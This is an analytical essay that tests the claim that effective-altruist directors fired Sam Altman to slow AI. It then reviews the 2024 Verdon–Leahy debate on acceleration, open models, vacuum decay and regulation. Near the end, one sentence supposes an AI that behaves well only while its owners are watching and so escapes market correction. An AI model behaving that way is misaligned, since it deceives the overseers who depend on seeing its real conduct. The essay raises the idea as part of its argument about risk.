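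The argument is that two directors had EA ties, that people in EA fear AI and want it slowed, and that the board therefore fired Altman to slow it. This seemed much more persuasive than it deserved to because the directors had accused a popular man of something serious and would not say what it was.

### Which directors had EA ties?

The first step is true, and OpenAI had made it look worse by denying it. The week before the firing, a company spokesman told VentureBeat, "None of our board members are effective altruists." The Daily Beast easily showed otherwise. Much of its evidence concerns Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned foundation that has funded more AI safety work than anyone else. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds the foundation.

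| Director who voted to remove Altman | Known connection to EA |
|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Worked at Open Philanthropy, spoke at EA conferences, sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Tasha McCauley | Sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sits on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana |
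| Ilya Sutskever | None beyond a shared belief that superintelligence could be very dangerous |

The news site Semafor counted D'Angelo among three directors with "deep ties" to EA and described Sutskever as broadly sympathetic. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one of them. Lovely also searched the movement's main forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. A forum search is a crude test, since a person can hold EA views without being discussed there. But D'Angelo's seat on the board of a former colleague's software company is hardly a deep tie to that colleague's philosophy. Lovely also pointed out that Sutskever's worry about superintelligent machines is not unique to EA, since Alan Turing shared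 it.

Semafor was mostly explaining why the firing went so badly, and only secondarily why it happened. Its reporters thought EA people were insular and detached from practical expertise, and "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms." Lovely replied that half of those who fired Altman held senior positions at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. (Lovely also noticed that Semafor brought up Bankman-Fried without mentioning that he had once been its own biggest outside investor.)

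Lovely had the better argument about D'Angelo, but Semafor's complaint about inexperience has held up. Sutskever, one of the two company founders in Lovely's count, was chief scientist, a job that does little to prepare someone to remove a chief executive. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 why the process had been rushed, he said the board was inexperienced "in board matters", which was at least as true of him as of the two effective altruists.

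### Does EA want AI slowed?

The second step treats EA as a unified group with a single policy, which it has never been. In OpenAI's early years, Open Philanthropy gave it at least $30 million, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, joined OpenAI's board, and Toner later took over his seat. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic with her brother Dario and other former OpenAI staff. People and money from EA therefore helped to build two of the companies whose products accelerationists most admire. That does not fit well with a plan to slow AI down, although an accelerationist could answer that the aim was always control.

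Altman and the people who fired him also shared a fear of AI. Lovely notes that Altman had signed a public statement about the danger in May 2023. He and the directors might still have disagreed about how fast to develop it. Toner reportedly wanted OpenAI to move much more slowly than he did, and Altman was trying to raise money for a company that would make AI chips. In Platformer's view, this plan conflicted with his job, since a successful chip company could greatly speed up AI development.

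The choice of Shear is better evidence for the coup reading. Two months earlier he had said he would cut the pace of AI development from ten to two, a view that would have suited a board that wanted a slowdown. But when he took the job, he wrote that he would not have accepted it without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. The directors' first choice had been Murati, who ran the company's research and product work and was not known for wanting to stop that work.

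### What did the denials rule out?

Several people said publicly that safety was not the reason for the firing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on the Saturday that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote the next day that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". Neither man had been on the board when it acted, though Shear said he had checked the reasoning before accepting the job. Lightcap also wanted to end the crisis and reassure customers.

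Accelerationists had some reason to doubt this. Sutskever had told staff that the removal was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, and some of them took him to mean that the company was moving too fast. But he was closely paraphrasing the nonprofit's mission statement, which a director could cite to justify nearly any decision.

Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct a longer inquiry, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, or the pace of development. They blamed a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never released the full report. The company had a commercial reason to welcome a finding that its products were not the problem. But the new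 board had no reason to protect the old one from the charge of ideology, and a finding that the directors had acted out of ideological panic would have suited Altman.

These denials are narrowly worded. Shear ruled out a *specific* disagreement, such as one over whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. The directors could still have worried more generally that they could not trust what Altman told them about how OpenAI checked its models, and their later testimony was largely about this.

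### Who brought the complaints?

The main case against Altman came from his own executives. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, taken in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, Sutskever described how he assembled it. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not acted because it did not seem feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and several departures in 2023 created that majority.

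Sutskever, who wanted the board to fire Altman, then wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. As best he recalls, D'Angelo, the outside director who was not an effective altruist, had asked him for the supporting screenshots.

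Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati, as did much of the rest of the memo. In it, Sutskever wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim he had heard from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not speak to several other people whose experiences he described, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This reflects badly on the directors, who seem to have checked very little before dismissing the head of one of the most important companies in the world. But it does not support the coup story, because the complaint, however badly checked, was still about lying.

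Sutskever was unlikely to have been part of an EA conspiracy. He rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and was only vaguely aware that Toner had been connected with Open Philanthropy. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he told Altman that he supported removing her from the board. He also complained that Altman had not refused outright when Dario Amodei, before leaving OpenAI, wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired.

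That paper also helps explain why the board moved quickly. Altman tried to get Toner off the board after it appeared, according to press reports that CJR collected, and she and Sutskever took the attempt as further evidence against him. Four of the six directors were ready to remove Altman. If one of his allies had replaced Toner, his opponents would have had only three votes, so they had a reason to act before that could happen, whatever they thought about AI. CJR also calls Altman's effort to oust Toner an "attempted coup", so the word could describe either side's actions in a fight over who controlled the board.

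Toner gave a similar account from her side when Musk's case came to trial in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report her testimony that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed the memo in court and said he had later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

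All these witnesses had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley would rather be remembered for objecting to lies than for panicking about dangerous AI. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, and Murati now runs another AI company. Their account is credible because people with such different interests agree on the main point, and because Sutskever wrote his memo before the firing, when nobody needed an excuse for it. Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

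### Safety was part of the complaint

The coup interpretation has stronger support in what Altman allegedly lied about, since several of the examples concern OpenAI's procedures for checking whether a model was safe to release.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led to the firing. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.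 She also had grievances unrelated to safety. For instance, Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

The best-documented example involves a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever's memo had a section on it, but in 2025 he admitted that he knew of it only secondhand and did not know whether the model had gone through review. Murati supplied some of the missing detail in May 2026. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati testified Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review, and that she said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

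Murati is not a perfect witness. She supplied the evidence against Altman, took his job when the board offered it, and then worked for his return. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, judged that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story. But here she was testifying about something Altman had said to her directly.

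This complaint is hard to classify as being about either honesty or safety. If Altman misled Murati, he did so about a safety review, and the directors had to rely on such reviews because they could not test the models themselves. McCauley also connected the two subjects, describing "buckets of concerns" that included lies and resistance to oversight. She said the board doubted whether it could really supervise the company just when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

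Sutskever had reasoned similarly. He told three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to an *Atlantic* article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees and summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Toner and McCauley already believed that Altman's job gave him responsibility for the future of humanity and that he could not be trusted with it, and they read Sutskever's memos as confirmation, according to a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation excerpted by Readwise.

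So the directors' beliefs about AI probably did affect the decision. A director who thinks OpenAI may build the most dangerous machine in history will tolerate much less evasiveness from its chief executive, even one who has built a product used all over the world, than a director who thinks of it as a software company. An accelerationist can fairly say that without those beliefs Altman might have kept his job.

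But OpenAI had asked its directors to think like this. Its founders, including Altman, created the nonprofit because they thought AGI was too dangerous to leave to ordinary commercial incentives. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that safety was a core part of the mission and that a board could not accept a chief executive evading a review, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that its version of the facts was true. Still, a director with no interest in EA would have found the same general duty in OpenAI's charter.

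### The call with Anthropic

One episode from that weekend does look like what accelerationists had suspected. On the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, OpenAI's directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who was on the call, recalls in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly.

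OpenAI's own lawyer, Sarah Eddy, elicited this. Shortly before, she had asked Sutskever about the connections between Toner, Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, Karnofsky's wife and Anthropic. The company's lawyers were thus raising the elements of the EA coup theory in a legal proceeding two years after the posts on X.

People who were there disagree about who wanted the merger, and nobody has produced a document that settles it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and remembers the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute reported that, after the transcript came out, Toner wrote that she had not set up the call and that he was wrong about the other directors' support.

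The call is suggestive, but it came after the firing, when OpenAI had lost its chief executive and risked losing its investors too. Directors in that situation might well look for another company to take it over, and Anthropic had leaders who knew OpenAI from the inside. If the purpose of the firing was a merger, it is strange that the man who started the process didn't know about the merger idea beforehand and hated it when he heard.

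It is also unclear whether a merger would have slowed AI. Anthropic was building large models of its own. A single company might have felt less pressure to hurry, and Platformer noted reports that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT partly because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. But a merger would also have combined two of the strongest research teams in the world, which a "decel" would be unlikely to want.

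Accelerationists also made much of a remark by Toner. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever remembers her putting it even more bluntly. The remark sounded like a confession to many people, and employees quoted it in their letter.

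Toner's reply is defensible as a statement about the charter. A nonprofit whose duty is to humanity must be able to imagine circumstances in which closing its company is right. Sutskever accepted this for extreme hypothetical cases, but his answer at that moment was "definitely" no. Toner's reply shows that she did not think the company's survival came before everything else. But it was a terrible thing to say to the bosses of several hundred people during a crisis, and it gave her opponents their best quotation.

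### Taking part and causing

The coup story is partly right. People with EA ties took part in the firing, and it could not have happened without them. If Altman and Brockman had voted to keep Altman, and either Toner or McCauley had joined them, the board would have tied 3–3. But the same is true of Sutskever and D'Angelo, so the vote count cannot show whose motives mattered.

A better test is what someone without EA beliefs did with the same information. D'Angelo comes close to being that person. He was an outside director who ran a technology company, and after hearing Sutskever's complaints he voted with Toner and McCauley. Of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, only he kept his seat, which suggests that Altman's side did not regard him as a fanatic. One case does not prove much, and D'Angelo may have had his own worries about AI. But if EA beliefs explained the firing, the effective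 altruists would have split from the rest of the outside directors, and instead they all voted the same way.

The evidence also contains no plan to slow AI development. If the directors had fired Altman for that purpose, they would probably have cancelled a product, halted a training run or at least argued with him about doing so. The memo instead describes conflicting promises, aggrieved executives and disputes over who was in charge. Some of it concerns safety reviews, but a board that wanted those reviews done honestly was asking the company to follow its existing rules, which is a much smaller demand than a slowdown.

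The word "coup" is also misleading, because it usually implies that the people who carried it out had no right to do so, and OpenAI's rules gave the board the power to fire the chief executive. Altman had often cited that power as a reason to trust the company. The directors did govern badly, using the power secretly and clumsily and without warning their largest investor.

### What the story did to each side

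Accelerationists gained a great deal in the short run. CJR concluded that those who wanted faster AI research appeared to have won, with Toner and Sutskever gone from the board. It quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who thought that an attempt to slow AI down would end up accelerating it. Evans assumed, as most people did by then, that the board had fired Altman to slow AI down. Armstrong and Khosla had decided that safety advocates were dangerous to have on a board without relying on e/acc's arguments from physics. The episode was excellent publicity for e/acc's founders, who had been making the same case against safety advocates to small audiences since 2022.

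Safety advocates lost standing even though most of them had nothing to do with the firing. Platformer thought the directors had been right to worry but wrote that they had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks". The directors' silence was especially damaging. If they had published a few of the examples that came out later, opponents would have had to argue about whether Altman had told the truth, but instead the argument was about EA.

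Some effective altruists harshly criticised their own side. A commenter in the *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread*, on the movement's forum, wrote that EA had tried to "play politics" with OpenAI. The commenter said it had lent Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him, then avoided criticising him, and finally attacked him by surprise. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to groups linked to EA, told Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary governance schemes of this kind. Accelerationists could read that as an admission of failure, but it is also an argument for binding regulation, which they opposed.

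Later evidence has improved the former directors' standing, though mostly among people who were still following the case. Few who read the *New Yorker* investigation could believe that the complaint about candour had been a pretext. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he could be trusted with the technology, and that staff had compiled memos of alleged deceptions. Those staff included Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so a suspicious reader can still see a connection to that company.

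None of this returned the former directors to the board. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience. She also testified that in 2024 she learned the company was dissolving her team and another that worked on controlling advanced AI. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Altman remained in charge. The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to fire him.

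## What did Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy argue in their 2024 debate?

On 3 February 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published a debate of nearly three hours between Verdon and Leahy. The host, Tim Scarfe, rarely intervened. The chapter called "AI discussion" starts at 1 hour 2 minutes, and the subject changes to war five minutes later. Leahy told Verdon that "AGI is not the main thing I care about" and that he cared about "the stewardship of technology". He said he would have worried about nuclear weapons if he had been born 50 years earlier.

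A commenter quotes those words from a machine transcript under *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a viewer's running notes on LessWrong, which themselves paraphrase the debate. The viewer, who was closer to e/acc on practical questions, lost patience with both men, especially Leahy. MLST also had the Society Library map the debate. The organisation breaks public arguments down into claims and evidence so that decision-makers can follow them, as You Are Not So Smart's *How one organization is attempting to end analysis paralysis* (2024) explains. The debate needed such a map because both men kept accusing each other of "bait and switch".

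### Is any technology worth banning?

Leahy began by asking whether society should ban any technology. Verdon took about ten minutes to agree that it possibly should. This was a concession from the co-founder of a movement that trusts markets over central authority, because anyone who accepts some bans has to say which technologies should be banned.

They then spent eight minutes on leaded petrol. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines knocking. Motorists liked it, but their exhausts poisoned other people, especially children, and the United States did not finish removing it from petrol for cars until 1996. The example is a problem for anyone who expects markets to weed out harmful products, because the harm fell on people other than the buyer. But it could also support Verdon's side, since people noticed the harm, passed laws and recovered without anyone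 having planned for it in 1921.

Leahy next gave an example in which recovery would be impossible. He asked what people should do if somebody had a device that could collapse the false vacuum, and whether they should hide it.

In physics, the vacuum is the state that the fields filling space settle into when there are no particles around. Imagine a ball resting in a dip partway down a hillside. It stays where it is, although there is a lower valley it could roll into. If our vacuum is like that dip, physicists call it "false", and a bubble of the lower-energy "true" vacuum could in principle form somewhere. Making the bubble's surface costs energy, and converting its interior releases energy. If the surface costs σ per unit of area and the interior releases ε per unit of volume, a bubble of radius R has energy

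E = 4πσR² − (4/3)πεR³.

A bubble smaller than 2σ/ε lowers its energy by shrinking until it disappears, while a larger one does so by growing. The larger bubble would spread at close to the speed of light and change the properties of particles so much that atoms as we know them could not exist. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum may be false, but also that it should last far longer than the current age of the universe, and nobody knows how to trigger a collapse.

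Leahy had described a similar scenario to Hotz the previous August, involving a device that anyone could make from kitchen tools. One commenter on the notes posted to LessWrong traces the vacuum question to Bostrom's vulnerable world paper, which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that draws it.

Verdon countered by asking what would happen if there were dangerous aliens. The notes don't record how he developed this, but the obvious point is that a civilisation that grows slowly out of caution could be destroyed by a threat it is too weak to resist. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that not advancing is safe. They discussed it for two minutes and spent about as long on how much risk each would tolerate before moving on.

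The viewer begged them to discuss the actual topic. Leahy later explained on X that he asks such questions to establish what would follow if a claim were true before arguing about whether it is true. For instance, he might ask whether people should release AGI openly if it were dangerous. If someone would release it anyway, as Hotz had said he would, arguing about the danger is pointless because it wouldn't change his mind. If the person would not release it, their disagreement depends on whether AGI is dangerous, and they can discuss that. Leahy complained that this approach can still use up all the time if the other person takes 20 minutes to answer a yes-or-no question.

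Verdon had a reason to resist. On an X Space the day after the debate came out, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he complained that effective altruists and rationalists start from science-fiction assumptions and then challenge others to find a flaw in the logic, when in his view the flaw is in the assumptions. He is right that agreeing to hide a universe-destroying device has no bearing on whether AI resembles one. But he could have answered "Yes, and AI isn't like that," and the two men would have reached their real disagreement within minutes.

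### Growth, puppies and friendship

At 39 minutes they turned to the goals of e/acc. Leahy argued that someone who cares about growth above everything cannot really care about anything else, because they will choose growth whenever the two conflict. He said he himself valued things like puppies, happiness and friendship.

The viewer called this a slippery slope argument that would discredit anyone's values. By the same reasoning, a person who likes puppies would let everyone starve, because nobody would stop cuddling puppies to grow food. But Leahy had named several things he valued, and they limit one another. A person who wants puppies, happiness and friendship has reasons to stop cuddling and cook dinner that someone with a single ultimate goal lacks.

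A commenter defended Leahy with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Richer countries tend to have healthier children, so growth is a decent guide to welfare within the range people have experienced. It doesn't follow that the fastest-growing possible world would have the healthiest children, or any children at all. This only matters if Verdon treats growth as the ultimate goal. During the debate, he briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values, which answers Leahy's argument but also gives up much of what distinguishes e/acc.

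Verdon then asked why Leahy liked friendship, and answered that evolution had hard-coded it. Leahy repeatedly accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The distinction is usually credited to David Hume, who argued that facts about how the world is cannot by themselves show how it ought to be. The viewer thought the accusation was wrong and that Leahy was showing off, another commenter thought it was right, and a third complained that Leahy never explained the mistake to the audience.

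People probably like friendship because it helped their ancestors survive. They also like sugar because calories once helped their ancestors survive, but it doesn't follow that the purpose of life is to consume as many calories as possible. Verdon made the same kind of error if he meant that the ultimate purpose of friendship is growth, and that Leahy should therefore value growth instead. But if he was only explaining where friendship came from, he made no such error and Leahy had no reason to object.

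As Leahy remarked, their views of the world were otherwise quite close. In MLST's *e/acc, AGI and the future* (2024), which contains interviews filmed on the day of the debate, he describes life as a process that "rides entropy", a phrase that would fit in an e/acc blog post. He also separates moral questions into what people can know, how they should decide, and what they happen to find beautiful or good. Verdon's physics bears on the first two. How many puppies there should be is a question of the third kind, which no equation can answer.

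### From a fighter jet to an AI model

Verdon brought up war and global competition. After a few minutes on these topics, Leahy asked whether the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, and he demanded an answer more than once. He then said he was only probing Verdon's intuition, not making a point, and immediately asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source.

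Most people would keep at least some weapon designs secret, and his point was that they have the same reason to keep secret an AI model that produces such designs on request. The model is as useful to an attacker as the design itself, and perhaps more useful, because it can also answer questions and fix mistakes. A developer who releases a model's weights releases everything the model can be made to produce, including designs nobody has thought to ask for yet.

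The argument is sound within its limits, but the F-16 is a poor example, as even one of Leahy's admirers said in the comments. A blueprint is useless to a terrorist who lacks a jet engine factory, a runway and a trained pilot, and a country that has those things could probably build a fighter without it. A better example would have been a weapon for which the knowledge is the hardest part to obtain.

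Leahy also knew the case for openness from experience, because before founding Conjecture he had co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built language models and gave them away. The Modern CTO Podcast now introduces him as the US director of ControlAI who led Conjecture until 2026.

Verdon answered that keeping something dangerous secret still leaves it in somebody's hands. He explained this fear most fully on the Space the next day. In AlphaGrowth's transcript, he predicts that governments and other central bodies will use very powerful AI to steer people psychologically, and that the only protection is a personal AI that those bodies do not control. He therefore opposed registering graphics chips like guns and giving governments hardware back doors, and he wanted people to be free to share open models. He accepted some gap in AI power between the authorities and everyone else, but said it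 should stay "within a certain range" so that nobody can use AI to impose a tyranny.

Verdon's view came partly from personal experience. He said he had lost his first Twitter account after posting that Covid came from a laboratory, a claim he believes but that remains unproven. He concluded that the people who offer to keep everyone safe had caused the pandemic and then silenced those who pointed it out, and that they would do the same with AI. Even someone who doubts his explanation of Covid can see why a person who lost his account over an opinion might not want similar institutions to control highly persuasive AI.

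Leahy worried that a stranger might misuse a powerful model, while Verdon worried that its owner might. Both worries are reasonable, and the next part of the debate, on offence and defence, was about how to weigh them. Verdon's remedy works when people can defend themselves with the same technology used to attack them. A personal AI could plausibly warn its user about propaganda or fraud. It could do much less about an engineered virus, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and everyone else has to avoid infection.

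A commenter on *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* argues that a machine gun is not a black ball, because for every gun a citizen gets, a large government has a hundred. A lethal virus that spreads for a long time before it kills would be one, since making genetic material is cheap while saving a single patient takes expensive hospital care and often fails. The commenter doubts that such a virus would work, since evolution would tend to remove the delayed killing mechanism. The commenter also thinks Verdon's best argument needs no thermodynamics. It is that humanity has been drawing balls quickly since the industrial revolution, the results have been good overall and no ball has been black. That record is evidence, although only people in a civilisation that has not drawn a black ball are around to consult it.

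Verdon's worry about concentrated power is a strong objection to letting a few companies or agencies keep dangerous models for themselves. It is a much weaker objection to Leahy's preference that nobody build such models yet. Leahy distrusted the powerful about as much as Verdon did, saying, "I just don't trust our institutions."

### Should e/acc want to destroy the universe?

About an hour after raising the vacuum device, Leahy came back to it. He had got Verdon to say that e/acc is not about maximising entropy, a measure of how spread out and disordered energy is. Verdon said it was about maximising free energy, so Leahy asked whether e/acc should want to collapse the false vacuum.

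Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. For a system at a steady temperature it is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. When a charged battery runs down, the total amount of energy stays the same, but it ends up in slightly warmer air, which cannot run anything. Using free energy therefore destroys it, and someone who literally wanted to maximise it would leave every battery charged and every tank full, which would be the opposite of e/acc. Commenters on the notes spotted the slip and suggested that Verdon meant maximising the *rate* at which free energy is used up, which matches what he had written elsewhere.

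Leahy's question follows from that corrected version. If using up free energy fast is good, a collapsing vacuum looks like the best thing that could happen, even though it would kill everyone. The formula has no term for deaths, and the energy released would grow with the cube of the bubble's radius, which no civilisation could come close to matching.

The viewer thought this was bad faith, because Verdon obviously does not want to destroy the universe and anyone would look like a lunatic if Leahy got them to state a goal and then pushed it to the limit. The viewer pointed out that if Leahy wants to stop AI, human extinction would certainly stop it. Another commenter replied that Leahy wants to stop AI so that people survive, so he has every reason to reject a method that kills them.

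There is a better defence of Leahy's question, and it comes from a commenter who thought he had debated very badly. Normally, when people say they value something, listeners assume some sensible exceptions. But Verdon says that his values come from physics, and in particular from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, on which Jeremy England's theory of life builds. The theorem compares the probability that a process produces an amount of entropy σ (measured in units of Boltzmann's constant) with the probability that the reversed process consumes the same amount:

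P(forward, +σ) / P(reverse, −σ) = e^σ.

For σ = 10, the ratio is about 22,000, so the forward process is far more likely than the reverse. The exponent contains only σ, so it doesn't account for whether producing more entropy would be disastrous. If Verdon takes his goal from the exponent, he has to accept whatever maximises it.

Another commenter asked how anyone would harness the energy of vacuum decay. Nobody could, because in the standard theory nearly all of it goes into driving the bubble's wall outwards. Verdon could reasonably reply that he wants *civilisation* to capture and use more energy for as long as possible, and a dead civilisation captures none. But the word "civilisation" does not appear in the theorem. Verdon would have to add it because he cares about civilisation, and then the physics would no longer be the reason for his values. Leahy had been making the same point,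 less helpfully, each time he repeated that "is" is not "ought".

The question was also less far-fetched than it sounds. Verdon showed no sign of wanting everyone dead, but some people do accept conclusions of this kind. One commenter says that Nick Land accepted human extinction as a good outcome, and reads Leahy's jibe about a "Fisher-Price Nick Land" as a complaint that Verdon had borrowed Land's ideas without facing their consequences. A commenter on an earlier LessWrong post, *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, relays a friend's view that e/acc's original manifesto was valuable for saying openly that humanity isn't special. The friend thought that utilitarian effective altruists more or less have to agree if they think more consciousness is good regardless of who has it.

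### What would Leahy do instead?

By this point Leahy had spent most of an hour and three quarters questioning Verdon. The conversation then turned to what Leahy himself would do, and then to institutions and regulation. That last chapter lasted 36 minutes, far longer than any other.

His starting point was that "our civilization is just not able to handle powerful technology". He would not trust any existing government, leader or distributed system with it. But he thought that people could build institutions able to handle it without catastrophe, and he wanted that work, along with policy to match, to come before the technology. He also wanted limits on competition. Firms and people compete in all sorts of ways, but states forbid them to compete by killing each other, and Leahy thought this was what makes the other kinds of competition bearable. (He illustrated it with a remark about a headshot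 that one of his defenders found "just plain rude", and that Verdon later treated on X as a call for violence.)

Leahy's call to improve institutions is rather thin as a programme. It doesn't tell people what to do, unlike the temporary cap on computing power he had proposed when he debated Hotz. Verdon's questions focused on this gap. The first was who would keep a powerful safety body in check. In AlphaGrowth's transcript, Verdon says that safety advocates "never have an answer" to this, and that they object to concentrated power mainly because they aren't the ones who have it. Leahy's distrust of existing institutions made the question harder for him, because a government that can't be trusted with superintelligence may not be trustworthy enough to stop everyone else from building it. He could reply that enforcing a ban is much easier than controlling a superintelligence, just as a state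 doesn't have to be wise to keep people from owning anthrax. That is a decent reply, but it doesn't address the possibility that the enforcer would secretly build a superintelligence for itself.

Verdon's second question was how anyone would know it was safe to continue. He said that if a system must be shut down until someone can show it has no chance of causing disaster, it will stay off for good, because nobody can prove that about a system so complicated. He pointed out that nobody understands the human brain either, yet people get along with other brains. Like Hotz, he argued that people already live with companies more intelligent than any individual, and he added that trade keeps those companies reasonably well behaved. Safety advocates do need to say what evidence would satisfy them. Verdon's comparison with companies is weaker, because companies consist of people, who need food and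 air and can go to prison.

Leahy's worst answer was to Verdon's argument about freedom. Verdon said that some people want to build things and others would rather live in the woods as Luddites, and that everyone should be able to choose. Leahy replied by comparing libertarians to house cats, which rely completely on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. Even the defender who thought Leahy was right about everything admitted that this was a quip. Leahy could have answered that people who move to the woods can avoid smartphones but not a pandemic or a collapsing vacuum, so freedom of choice doesn't settle what to do about risks that fall on everybody.

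### Rolling the dice

In his clearest argument, near the end of the debate, Leahy said that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, will eventually "roll death". He did not claim to know which technology would go wrong, or when, and said that things might go well for a hundred years or even a thousand.

The arithmetic supports him if the annual chance of catastrophe stays constant. If that chance is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, a civilisation has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. But if p starts at 0.1% and falls each year by a hundredth of its current value, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90%. So a civilisation is certain to die out eventually only if it doesn't reduce the risk fast enough.

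Verdon denied that he wanted such a civilisation. When Leahy said that doom would follow if people did nothing about policy and institutions, Verdon agreed that they should do all that but said, "I just think right now it's far too early". The viewer agreed with Verdon and said that Leahy was attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone proposes accelerating no matter what happens. The viewer compared planning for superintelligence now with planning for overpopulation on Mars. A commenter replied that Mars cannot currently support anyone, so even one person would overpopulate it. On that view, AI companies are putting everyone at risk while basic questions about survival are still being asked.

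Leahy asked how anyone would know when the right time had come. Verdon could only say that it wasn't now. Leahy eventually shouted, "You don't have a plan!"

Verdon answered on the Space the following day, without naming Leahy. He said doomers want a detailed plan for controlling everything, but nobody can predict a complex system well enough to make one. He wanted many layers of feedback instead. He said a programmer who sees the results of a change within seconds can control many details, while a government that sees only a few rough statistics should adjust only a few things. (He called this an "open control loop", but engineers use that term for a system that ignores feedback, the opposite of what he was describing.) He expected markets to do most of the correcting. A nasty AI would get no chips from its makers and no money from customers, so it would die out and the friendly ones would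 multiply, as happened when people turned wolves into dogs.

Feedback is a good way to run most things, and it is how societies eventually dealt with leaded petrol. But it works only if people respond quickly enough for the rate at which the problem grows. If a law takes two years to pass, a harm that doubles every ten years will grow by about 15% in that time, which is manageable, while one that doubles every month will be nearly 17 million times larger. Markets also correct only the problems that customers notice and care about. Dog breeders could see which puppies bit people, but an AI that behaves well only while its owners are watching would still sell because they wouldn't see it misbehave.

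### "Not yet" or "never"?

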